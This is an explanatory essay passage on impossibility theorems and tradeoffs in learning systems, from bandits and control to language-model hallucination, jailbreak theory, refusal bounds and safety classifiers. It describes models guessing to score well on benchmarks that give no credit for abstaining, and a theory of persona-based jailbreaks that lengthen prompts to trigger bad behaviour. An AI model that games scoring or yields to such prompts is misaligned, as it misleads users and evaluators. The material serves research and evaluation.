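These algorithms are also sensitive to wrong assumptions. Fan and Glynn show that if the true variance of normally distributed rewards is twice what KL-UCB assumes, the tail of the regret distribution falls only like 1/√x. Expected regret then grows at least almost as fast as √T, instead of the log T expected when the assumed variance is correct. Correlation between successive rewards has a similar effect even if the assumed variance is right. Correlation may matter more for real agents, because their successive results are rarely independent.

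Multiplying the amount of exploration in KL-UCB by 1 + b makes the probability that regret exceeds x fall as 1/x^(1+b) or faster, instead of as 1/x, but it also multiplies the expected regret by 1 + b. For two arms with mean rewards of 1 and 0.5, the theoretical expected regret over 10,000 rounds is about 37. Doubling the exploration raises this to about 74. In return, exceeding a regret level ten times as high becomes at least a hundred times less likely, where with the original amount of exploration it is only ten times less likely.

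The heavy tail is class-bound, because it is a property of optimised algorithms and disappears for algorithms that explore more. But Fan and Glynn also prove a universal bound. Any algorithm that achieves the lighter tail in every environment of a family must have an expected regret at least 1 + b times the Lai–Robbins minimum as T grows. The modified KL-UCB reaches this bound. Protection against rare losses therefore reduces average performance, though a cautious designer would usually be happy to make that trade.

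### Learning to control a plant from data

The same argument applies to agents that control physical systems. Suppose the plant whose uncorrected deviation doubles at every step has a controller that follows the rule u = −1.5x. Its deviation is then multiplied by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 at each step. In another plant, the uncorrected deviation might grow by a factor of only 1.25, and corrections might have half the effect. The same rule then multiplies that plant's deviation by 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 as well.

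A controller that follows this rule can never distinguish the two plants, but cancelling the deviation takes a gain of 2 for one plant and 2.5 for the other. An agent that learns while it works has to depart from the rule, and temporarily control the plant less well, to find out which gain it needs.

Lee, Ziemann and colleagues (2023), in *The Fundamental Limitations of Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, study the case where all the experiments take place beforehand. A linear-quadratic regulator minimises the same cost as an LQG controller but can measure the plant's whole state. The learner receives N recordings of T steps each from a plant it does not know, and then has to choose a controller. The result is

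excess cost ≥ c/(NT)

The excess cost is how much worse the learned controller performs than the best one. The constant c depends on the plant, how strongly the experiments excite it, and how much noise there is. It is large when a small change in the plant is hard to detect in the recordings but requires a very different controller.

The bound concerns the worst plant in a small neighbourhood, for the same reason that the bandit argument needed two environments. A learner could ignore its data and always return the best controller for one particular plant, and it would have no excess cost on that plant. Taking the worst case over all plants would go too far, because the constant has no upper limit even among stable plants with a single state.

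For many plants, c grows in proportion to the number of state variables times the number of inputs, and known methods come within a constant factor of this when there are no more inputs than states. Other plants are far harder, such as one Lee and colleagues describe, a chain of states in which each state affects the next with a strength of 2 and the controller can act only at one end. A small error in estimating the input's strength grows along the chain, so each additional state quadruples the lower bound.

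Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, extend the approach to plants whose state the controller can only partly measure. Their bound covers every algorithm that turns recorded data into a stabilising, time-invariant linear controller, so giving the controller a longer history of measurements does not avoid it. They apply the bound to an example inspired by the 1978 counterexample on LQG control and to a plant with a zero outside the unit circle, and find that learning these fragile systems takes a lot of data. This supports the observation by Xu and colleagues that training took longer as more of the pole was hidden.

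Both bounds hold for every learner that fits the description, but neither is a waterbed effect. Doubling the data halves the 2023 bound, and nothing else has to get worse, apart from the extra work of collecting the data. Experiments that excite the plant in the directions that matter for control can also lower the bound, much as more varied recordings help the imitation learners of Simchowitz and colleagues. The tradeoff between learning and controlling applies only when the agent has to do both at once.

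### The price of robustness

So far the agent has tried to do well in every environment it might face, but a designer can also look for the policy with the best worst case. In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a robust Markov decision process, these probabilities are uncertain, so the designer specifies a set of possible probabilities and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected return over that set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) is an introduction to the theory.

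Such a policy usually earns less than it could under normal conditions. This loss is known as the price of robustness, which *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) defines as the performance given up in the expected scenario by preparing for all the others.

A delivery robot has to cross a river. The bridge is normally open, and a ferry runs often only when the bridge is closed. The numbers are rewards for one delivery.

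| Plan | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the ferry | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Take the long way round | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Read a free traffic report, then choose | 10 | 8 | 8 |

Without the report, the robust choice is to take the long way round. No random mixture of the first three plans has a better worst case. On a normal day, the robot then earns 6 instead of the 10 it could have earned, so it gives up 4 for robustness.

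If reading the report doesn't reduce the robot's reward, the robot gives up nothing for robustness, and its worst case also improves. If reading it reduces the reward by 1, the robot earns 9 or 7, so it gives up 1 for robustness. The original loss came from committing to a route without knowing about the bridge.

The robot can also learn whether the bridge is open by trying it. Suppose it makes 100 deliveries and the bridge stays either open or closed throughout. The robot heads for the bridge on the first delivery and switches to the ferry if the bridge is closed. It earns 1,000 if the bridge is open and 792 if it is closed. Taking the long way round earns 600 in either case. Again, preparing for a closed bridge does not reduce what the robot earns on normal days.

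*Online MDP with Transition Prototypes* (Sun, Qi and Shen, 2024) proves a more general result for agents that know the true environment is one of a finite list of candidates. The algorithm identifies the true environment while following policies that are robust against the remaining candidates. Its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proposes preparing a small set of policies in advance and choosing among them while the agent runs. This moves much of the difficulty into planning, which the paper shows can be computationally very hard.

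Some of the lost reward can also come from a careless choice between equally safe policies. If a second long route gave a reward of 6 with the bridge closed and 7 with it open, both long routes would have the same worst case, and a method that optimizes only the worst case might pick either one. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines policies that keep the best worst-case guarantee and do as well as possible when the environment is less adverse.

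The grade depends on what the robot can observe. If it must commit before learning anything about the bridge, no policy available to it can guarantee more than 6, so the bound is universal for that set-up. If the information is available, the loss of 4 applies only to policies that ignore it and is therefore class-bound. The bound becomes universal again if someone can close or open the bridge after seeing which way the robot is heading, because the robot then can't learn anything about the next delivery from past ones. Learning by trial also fails if the first mistake is fatal, for instance if the robot drives off the end of a closed bridge.

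### Requirements that are not tradeoffs

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that can solve a decision task robustly, whatever its architecture or training, must have learned a causal model of how its data arise.

The two-environment argument gives an idea of why. Suppose a coding agent's logs show that tests usually fail when the server is slow. In one environment, the slow server makes the tests time out. In another, faulty code slows the server and makes the tests fail. The logs look the same in both, but installing a faster server stops the failures only in the first. An agent that handles this change well, whichever environment it is in, must have some way of representing what causes what.

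*General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result. Agents that can pursue many goals over several steps must have learned a model that predicts the effects of their actions, and one can recover that model from their policy. Agents that pursue only immediate results do not need such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot see the full state of their environment.

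An observer can recover a model from an agent's behavior. Suppose the observer wants to know the probability that an action succeeds. The observer offers the agent a choice between two goals for the next 100 attempts, to succeed at most k times or to succeed more than k times. A capable agent picks the second goal when k is small and the first when k is large. If it switches at around k = 70, the observer can infer that the action succeeds about 70 percent of the time.

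These theorems show that an agent needs a model of the world to be robust or general. They are not tradeoffs, because they do not show that having such a model makes the agent worse at anything. Similarly, in the data-rate theorem, a controller is not penalised for receiving more bits than it needs. The bandit problem does involve a tradeoff, because an agent that reaches a low enough regret in Low must have a higher regret in High, whatever else its designer improves.

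A requirement creates a tradeoff only if something limits how fully the agent can meet it. An agent with a fixed amount of memory might have to model one part of its environment less accurately to model another part better. A larger memory would relax that tradeoff. An agent that must give up reward to learn about its environment is closer to the bandit case. Richens and colleagues suggest that future work could derive limits on agents' capabilities from how hard their world models are to learn. The world-model theorems do not establish such a limit, so it would need its own proof, with a stated loss of reward for each observation.

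## Checking the impossibility theorems for language models

Several theorems about language models do state a loss. The best-known ones are about hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false statements. They don't prove that every language model must hallucinate, though people often cite them as proof of this.

### Calibration and facts seen once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) describes an idealised world in which each training document states at most one fact, and all the stated facts are true. The facts are arbitrary, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, so knowing some doesn't help anyone work out the others. False statements of the same kind greatly outnumber true ones. The model generates documents without a prompt.

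A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Kalai and Vempala apply the same idea to text. Take all the statements that a model generates with a given probability. The model is calibrated if, on average, those statements occur in real documents with that probability too. Miscalibration is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to make this true. The theorem then says that, for any training algorithm,

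hallucination rate + miscalibration ≥ share of facts seen once − small error terms

The share is a fraction of documents, not of distinct facts. If six of ten documents give Einstein's birthday, two give a second person's, and the last two each give the birthday of someone mentioned nowhere else, the share is 2/10.

Suppose that 200,000 of a million documents each state a fact that appears only once, and that there are a million false statements for every true one. At 99 percent confidence, the error terms total about 0.65 percent, so hallucination and miscalibration must add up to at least 19.3 percent. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about lunches state something found nowhere else. A calibrated model would then make up about half of the lunches it describes.

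The proof has three steps:

1. The share of facts seen once estimates how often the next document will state something new. To see why, take one document out of the training data at random. Its fact is new to the remaining documents exactly when it appeared once. In the example, about 20 percent of future documents will therefore state facts that the model has never seen.
2. A calibrated model must give about 20 percent of its probability to unseen statements. It could give them less only by putting seen and unseen statements in the same group, with equal probabilities, and there are too few seen statements to take much of a group's total.
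3. Nothing in the training data shows which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false. Almost all of the 20 percent therefore goes to falsehoods.

No theorem could raise this minimum by much. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that picks an unseen statement at random 20 percent of the time and otherwise repeats a seen one. Varying that percentage gives a family of models.

| Output drawn from unseen statements | Hallucination rate | Miscalibration |
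|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0% | 0% | 20% |

Within its idealised world, the theorem is a universal bound on the sum of the hallucination rate and miscalibration. Lowering one can raise the other, as in a waterbed, because probability taken from unseen statements has to go to seen ones, which is similar to the reason behind Kraft's inequality. But a model can also do worse on both measures. If it draws half of its output from unseen statements, it hallucinates 50 percent of the time and its miscalibration is 30 percent. The claim in the paper's title is class-bound because it covers only calibrated models, and the last row of the table shows an uncalibrated model that never hallucinates.

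Whether the bound constrains a model depends on what the model is for. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" even though it has no information about what the user ate, so it needs calibration. A chatbot answering a question does not need to mention lunches as often as people post about them. Kalai and Vempala themselves say that hallucination is not inevitable. They point to GPT-4, whose later training reduced both its hallucinations and its calibration, although OpenAI measured that calibration on a multiple-choice test rather than in the theorem's sense.

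The theorem also doesn't explain why a model would get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules, or why it would invent books and articles, since most real references appear in many places. Models did invent references, so this must have another cause, such as limited capacity.

For some kinds of fact, the error terms are so large that the bound is almost useless. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so at 99 percent confidence the error term for the ratio of facts to falsehoods is about 82 percent. The theorem also assumes that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, the error grows with the size of the corpus. The bound becomes useless once there are more documents than unseen statements per true one, which for birthdays takes a few hundred documents.

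### Generating an answer and judging one

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result that includes prompts and lets the model reply "I don't know". The result rests on the idea that producing a valid answer is at least as hard as recognising one.

Imagine a test in which half of the answers are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. The language model can serve as the judge. It accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. For a model trained on error-free data,

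error rate ≥ 2 × (share of answers misjudged) − V/E − miscalibration

where V is the number of valid answers. For birthdays V is 2, the right date and "I don't know".

The judge can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability of more than 1/E, which adds at least as much to the left side of the inequality as to the right. If it rejects valid answers, the training distribution puts some probability on answers to which the model gives low probability. A calibrated model gives all such low-probability answers the same total probability as the training distribution does. The few valid answers among them can account for only a little of that total, so the rest goes to errors.

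Miscalibration here means only the difference between the total probability that the model assigns to accepted answers and the total that the training distribution assigns to them. Kalai and colleagues show that this difference equals the slope of the training loss when one scales the model's probabilities for those answers up or down. If the slope is not zero, rescaling can still lower the loss. Ordinary pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, therefore tends to remove this kind of miscalibration, so the bound applies to a base model (one that has had only pretraining).

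For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate again depends on the share of facts that appear only once in training, with tighter error terms for birthdays. With 100 million training examples, 20 percent of them birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated model must give wrong birthdays at least 18 percent of the time. With a million examples, the minimum drops to about 8 percent because the theorem allows for more chance variation in a smaller sample. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

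Other errors come from the class of model. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model makes the same prediction for both, even though the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If both prompts are equally common, every trigram model is wrong at least half the time. This limit is class-bound and does not apply to models that can use the start of the sentence.

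The bound on arbitrary facts is also easy to avoid. A program that answers from a database or with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated as a model of text, because people don't write "I don't know" that often. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

They attribute the guessing that survives later training to how people score models. On most tests, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

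They propose stating a confidence level t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which does not match its formula), so the expected score for answering is positive only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and one with a 60 percent chance has an expected score of −0.6.

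If the test does not state the penalty, no model is best at every penalty level unless it is always right, because a bold model scores higher when the penalty is low and a cautious one scores higher when it is high. Once the question states t, a single model can do best at every level. The robot at the river avoided its tradeoff in the same way, by reading the traffic report before it chose a route.

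### What a spread across models can show

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Among the models tested by the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 percent, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the next lowest, at 11 percent. Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol.

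No theorem can show that every model must have a rate above 4 percent on this test, because Argon's rate is no higher than that. This is a modest conclusion, since a program that always says "I don't know" scores 0 and would rule out the same bound.

A bound that also involved accuracy would be more interesting. We can work out how often each model was right and wrong using the test's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 percent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22 percent wrong. Carbon's net score of 54 and its rate of 11 percent imply that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong. Fable therefore gave 9 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice for anyone for whom a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one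 does good.

This is an observed tradeoff between two models, and nothing suggests that either has reached a limit. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. OpenAI could not have improved both if the older model had already been on the frontier.

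The low rates do not refute the hallucination theorems either. Those theorems apply to calibrated models, and companies train these systems further after pretraining, often to reduce hallucination. Argon may have lost much of its calibration, in the theorems' sense, in reaching 4 percent, but the test does not measure calibration. A rate of 59 percent does not support the theorems, since a model that learned to do well on tests that don't penalize wrong answers would also guess a lot.

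Comparing hallucination rates is also risky because a model with a lower rate can give more wrong answers. Suppose one model knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly on the other 10, while a second model knows 40, guesses wrongly on 30 and leaves 30 blank. The first hallucinates on 100 percent of the questions it doesn't know and the second on 50 percent, but the second gives three times as many wrong answers.

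Other measures give very different numbers for the same system. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, then 2 percent a few hours later. Both are far below 51 percent, so OpenAI must be counting something else. A claimed minimum for "the hallucination rate" means little unless its author specifies the questions and the denominator.

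Some scoring has moved in the direction Kalai and colleagues want. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10 percent of the company's overall index on accuracy on these questions and another 5 percent on avoiding hallucination. If a model gets 60 percent right and abstains on the rest, one more guess raises its expected score only if the guess has a better than 56 percent chance of being right. The index therefore has an implicit confidence threshold, which varies with the model's accuracy.

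### Valid output and the full range of it

A model that repeats only what it has seen avoids hallucination but never produces anything new. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask whether an agent can produce new output that is always valid. In their setting, a language is an infinite set of valid strings. An adversary picks one language from a list the agent knows and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the agent must produce a new one. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid.

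"Language Generation in the Limit" proves that an agent can succeed at generation for every countable list of candidate languages, meaning a list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that for many such lists no agent can work out which language the adversary picked.

An agent that uses the first candidate containing all the strings seen so far fails if that candidate contains the whole true language and other strings as well, because no later string will rule it out. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines how Kleinberg and Mullainathan's agent avoids this. The agent considers more and more candidates over time, and keeps those that fit the data and lie inside every earlier candidate that fits. It then picks a new string from the last candidate it kept. Eventually it always keeps the true language,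 and any candidate it keeps later in the list lies inside the true language, so all of its strings are valid from then on.

This agent reduces its risk of error by choosing from a small set, which may leave out much of the true language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every successful agent has to give up range in this way, and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) took up the question in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. Kalai and colleagues summarise this work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

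An example with whole numbers shows why. One candidate, All, contains every number. The others contain every even number but only some odd ones. "Up to 5", for instance, contains 1, 3 and 5, and there is a similar candidate for every other odd number. The adversary proceeds as follows:

1. It reveals 1, 3 and 5, and then only even numbers. The language may be Up to 5, so an agent that wants to be valid must at some point stop producing higher odd numbers.
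2. Once the agent has stopped, the adversary reveals 7 and returns to even numbers. The language may now be Up to 7, so the agent must rule out 9 and above.
3. The adversary repeats this for every odd number. In the long run it reveals all the numbers, so the language was All, but the agent has ruled out half of the valid numbers again and again.

This applies to every agent, whatever its design or computing power. As with the two bandits, the agent faces environments that look the same for as long as the adversary chooses but require different behavior.

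The size of the loss depends on the list of candidate languages. With a finite list, the agent eventually loses nothing. Now suppose the list is infinite and consists of All and, for each number, "All except that number". An agent can produce every number except the smallest one it has not yet seen. If the language is All except 12, then 12 eventually becomes the smallest unseen number, and the agent's output is valid from then on. At any moment, this agent misses at most one valid number out of infinitely many.

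For lists like these, the tradeoff is a universal bound, since it covers every agent. Some lists fall outside it, and *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) describes the open question as resolved for a large family of language models, but not for all of them. It is also unclear whether the bound matters in practice. It concerns what happens eventually, which could be after any training run ends, and few users need a model that can produce every valid sentence.

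The tradeoff disappears if the agent also sees negative examples. If the adversary eventually labels every string as valid or invalid, the agent can use the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate before the true one disagrees with it about some string, and the label on that string rules the candidate out. After finitely many labels, the agent has found the true language and can produce all of it. In the example, only Up to 7 remains once the adversary has labelled 7 valid and 9 invalid.

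The limit comes from learning only from valid text. Pretraining is close to this, because a corpus does not usually mark invalid sentences. Later training supplies some negative examples when people or programs reject bad answers, but it never labels every string.

### A language model as a mixture of characters

Later training can also make a bad behavior rare without removing it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf and colleagues (2023) argue that making it rare is not enough against an adversary. They prove, "within the limits of this framework", that if a model has some chance of showing a behavior, there are prompts that can trigger it, with a probability that grows with prompt length.

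The framework treats the model as a mixture of behaviors, as if it wrote as either a well-behaved character or a badly behaved one. A prompt changes the odds between them, because some text is more likely to come from the bad character. Suppose the bad character starts with a weight of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely to come from it as from the good one. After 20 sentences, its weight is about 51 percent. If safety training makes the bad character a thousand times rarer, an attacker needs only about ten more sentences to reach the same weight.

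One reason to accept this picture is that it matches known attacks, such as the jailbreaks Wolf and colleagues cite, in which users got ChatGPT to drop its safeguards by having it play a malicious persona. There is also reason to expect something similar in a base model, because it learns from text by many writers and predicts the next word better if it can infer what sort of person is writing. The picture also fits the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, where wrong answers in the record led to more wrong answers.

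Calling a model a mixture assumes very little, because any model's possible outputs can be divided into good and bad ones. The stronger assumption is that each further sentence shifts the odds towards the bad part. A trained chatbot can instead treat the user's words as evidence about the user rather than about its own character, and refuse the twentieth malicious sentence more firmly than the first. For example, self-conditioning largely disappeared in the versions of Qwen3 trained to reason.

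The theorem is also about a model on its own, while an operator can limit the length of prompts or have a second program check each answer before anyone sees it. A prompt that exists may also be very hard to find, although attackers have often found them.

The result therefore applies only to models whose odds of misbehaving keep growing as the prompt gets longer. One can test this assumption by measuring how often attacks of increasing length succeed. If the success rate levels off well below 100 percent, the assumption fails for that model and that kind of attack.

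### Safety and usefulness

Wolf and colleagues' theorem concerns safety alone. A stronger claim would be that every model must give up usefulness to become safer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) addresses a closely related question. It derives the highest reward that any alignment method can reach for a given KL divergence from the original model, and that reward can be a safety score.

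A simple method called best-of-N draws several responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the model gives a safe response to some prompt 80 percent of the time, both of two draws will be unsafe 4 percent of the time, so the method gives a safe response 96 percent of the time. Its KL divergence from the original model is 0.11, and no method can reach 96 percent with less. Complete safety would require 0.22. The paper also finds that best-of-N comes close to the limit on what any method can achieve at a given divergence in tests on real data for safety and summarisation.

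This limit is a universal bound because it holds for every method that starts from the same model. But the tradeoff is between safety and distance from the original model, and a model can move away from the original without becoming less useful. In the example, the safe responses keep their relative probabilities, and a user who wanted one of them loses nothing. Proving a tradeoff between safety and usefulness would also require proving that moving away from the original model makes the answers worse.

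A simpler argument does give a bound on usefulness. Suppose nurses and poisoners both ask a chatbot about dangerous doses of a drug, and for each prompt it either helps or refuses. Let D be the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of passing any test that looks only at the prompt. It is 0 if both groups send the same prompts equally often, and 1 if their prompts never overlap. Then

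share of nurses refused + share of poisoners helped ≥ 1 − D

The chatbot's decision to help is such a test, so the rates at which it helps the two groups can differ by at most D. If D is 0.95 and the chatbot refuses 2 percent of nurses, it must help at least 3 percent of poisoners. If D is 0, the share of nurses refused and the share of poisoners helped add up to exactly 1 for every chatbot, which makes the tradeoff a conservation law.

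A chatbot that misreads many requests is well above the minimum and can improve on both counts until it gets there. To improve both further, the operator has to change the problem. One way is to check users' credentials, which raises D by giving the chatbot information beyond the prompt. Another is to have the chatbot give a partial answer, such as explaining how to treat an overdose without stating a lethal dose. This gives nurses most of what they need and poisoners little, and the bound no longer describes the choice because it assumes the chatbot either helps or refuses.

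## Testing whether a measured tradeoff can be moved

The bound for nurses and poisoners gives a minimum that an operator can compare with a chatbot's record. For most tradeoffs reported in AI systems, nobody has proved such a minimum. The evidence consists of measurements of existing systems, which don't show how well a better one could do.

### A procedure

Suppose someone measures twenty systems and finds that the safer ones are less useful. Four steps help to find out whether this tradeoff is unavoidable or only holds for those twenty.

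1. Fix the task and the disturbance class before measuring anything. For an image classifier, this means choosing the images and deciding how much an attacker may change them.
2. Plot the best known systems on both measures, and keep those that no other system beats on both. These form the frontier.
3. Try to beat the frontier by changing the method, the training data, the amount of computing and the information the system receives, preferably one at a time.
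4. Check whether any new system is better on both measures by more than the measurement error.

One such system refutes the claim that the old frontier was fundamental, though there could still be a limit further out. If the new system needed extra information, as the delivery robot needed a traffic report, a bound could also still hold for systems without that information.

Failed attempts to move a frontier are evidence for a conservation law but do not prove it, and the evidence is weak if the attempts were all alike. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to train a small language model out of a particular failure without significantly harming its general abilities. One of the failures was sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each method's score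 was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result.

In one run, the agents could build any training data but had to use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They tried more methods than in any comparison run, and the best closed 4.5 percent of the gap. In another run, they could also train the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and the best method closed 18.7 percent. With no restrictions, the best method closed 26.4 percent.

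Each figure comes from a single run, so its exact size is uncertain. But the apparent limit after more than 150 attempts with different data mostly reflected the training objective. The 26.4 percent may not be close to a limit either, because 98 percent of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### Accuracy and robustness in image classifiers

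A classifier that labels ordinary photographs correctly can fail when an attacker changes each pixel slightly. Training on attacked images helps, but usually makes the classifier less accurate on unchanged ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some data this loss is unavoidable.

The data are artificial. Each "image" belongs to one of two classes, say cat or dog, and has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is 1 or −1 and indicates the correct class 90 percent of the time. The 900 weak features are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. One weak feature is almost useless for identifying the class, but the average of all 900 identifies it 99.87 percent of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can make a cat's weak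 features look like a dog's, while its strong feature still indicates the same class as before.

Some images have a strong feature that points to cat and weak features that point to dog. Without an attacker, nearly all of them are dogs with a wrong strong feature, which 10 percent of dogs have. With an attacker, they include the 90 percent of cats whose strong feature is correct. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases. If it follows the weak features, it gets the 10 percent of dogs right but the 90 percent of cats wrong, so each point of ordinary accuracy it gains lowers its accuracy under attack by about nine points.

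| Classifier | Accuracy on unchanged images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong feature | 90% | 90% |
| Picks one of the other two rules at random | 94.9% | 45.1% |
| Uses only the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |

For these data, accuracy under attack can be at most nine times the error rate on unchanged images. This bound holds for every classifier, regardless of its size or how much data it was trained on.

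*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. It uses a version with a single weak feature that averages 3 for cats and −3 for dogs. If a cat's strong feature is wrong and its weak feature is 3, an attacker who changes the 3 to −3 makes both features point to dog. Among unaltered images with these values, dogs outnumber cats by almost 600 million to one, so the attacker has in effect replaced the cat with a dog. With 900 weak features, each change is tiny, but together they have the same effect. A fair test of robustness should allow only changes that don't change the right answer.

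*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the tradeoff between the two is "not intrinsic", because in the real image sets it examines, images of different classes lie far apart compared with the changes an attacker may make. Suppose any two images of different classes differ by more than 2r, and the attacker can change an image by at most r. A classifier can then give each image the class of the nearest unaltered image. An altered cat is still within r of the original cat and more than r away from every dog, so the classifier is always right.

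This reply covers only the images in the benchmark sets. Cats and dogs that look almost identical may exist but be too rare to appear in a test set. The classifier in the argument also needs the correct label of every original image, including the test images, whose labels a learner does not have.

A robust classifier can therefore exist without anyone being able to learn it from the available data. The "No Free Robustness" theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of data distributions for which perfectly robust classifiers exist and a learner can find a perfectly accurate classifier from examples. The paper warns against inferring from this that a learner could also find one that is both. People can classify photographs accurately and robustly, but we can't infer from this how much data a machine would need to do the same.

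The best measured tradeoff between accuracy and robustness has improved a lot, but robust classifiers are still less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. Ninety-eight of them classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, while an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The most robust of the 98 gets 93.6 percent of unchanged images right and 75.28 percent of attacked ones. It therefore beats every classifier with lower accuracy on unchanged images on both measures. That includes most of the 98, whose median accuracy on unchanged images is about 87.4 percent, so their robustness did not require such a large loss of accuracy.

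The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5 percent of unchanged images right, 5.9 points more than the most robust one. If the ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall once an attacker alters more than about 7 percent of the images. The loss of accuracy on unchanged images is much larger on harder tasks. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the ten most robust classifiers average 77.9 percent, compared with 91 percent for the best ordinary one.

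Part of the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary classifiers comes from comparing models with different designs. On CIFAR-10, robust classifiers are on average 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, but only 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design. The choice of baseline can also hide a loss of accuracy. One robust ImageNet classifier beat its matched baseline by 0.39 points, but Bunzel took some of the ImageNet baselines from an older training recipe when an improved one was available, so such a small lead is not good evidence that robustness doesn't reduce accuracy.

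The tradeoff between accuracy and robustness on these image sets is therefore an observed one. Bunzel's collection includes no classifier from after 2024, so it can't show whether the frontier has moved since then. The measured robustness could also be too high, because a stronger attack than the standard one could only lower it.

### Filters for dangerous requests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check a chatbot's conversations and block those that seek dangerous information, for example about chemical or biological weapons. A stricter classifier stops more attacks but tends to block more harmless requests, and a larger one costs more to run. Classifiers can therefore be compared on attacks stopped, harmless requests blocked and running cost.

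*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest version refused 0.05 percent of queries during a month of real traffic.

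The apparent drop in refusals, by a factor of almost eight, compares two figures that come from different samples and count different things. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own implementation of the earlier design, which refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. The table gives their figures for four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

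| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found by testers | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Checks each answer together with its prompt | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheap first check | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

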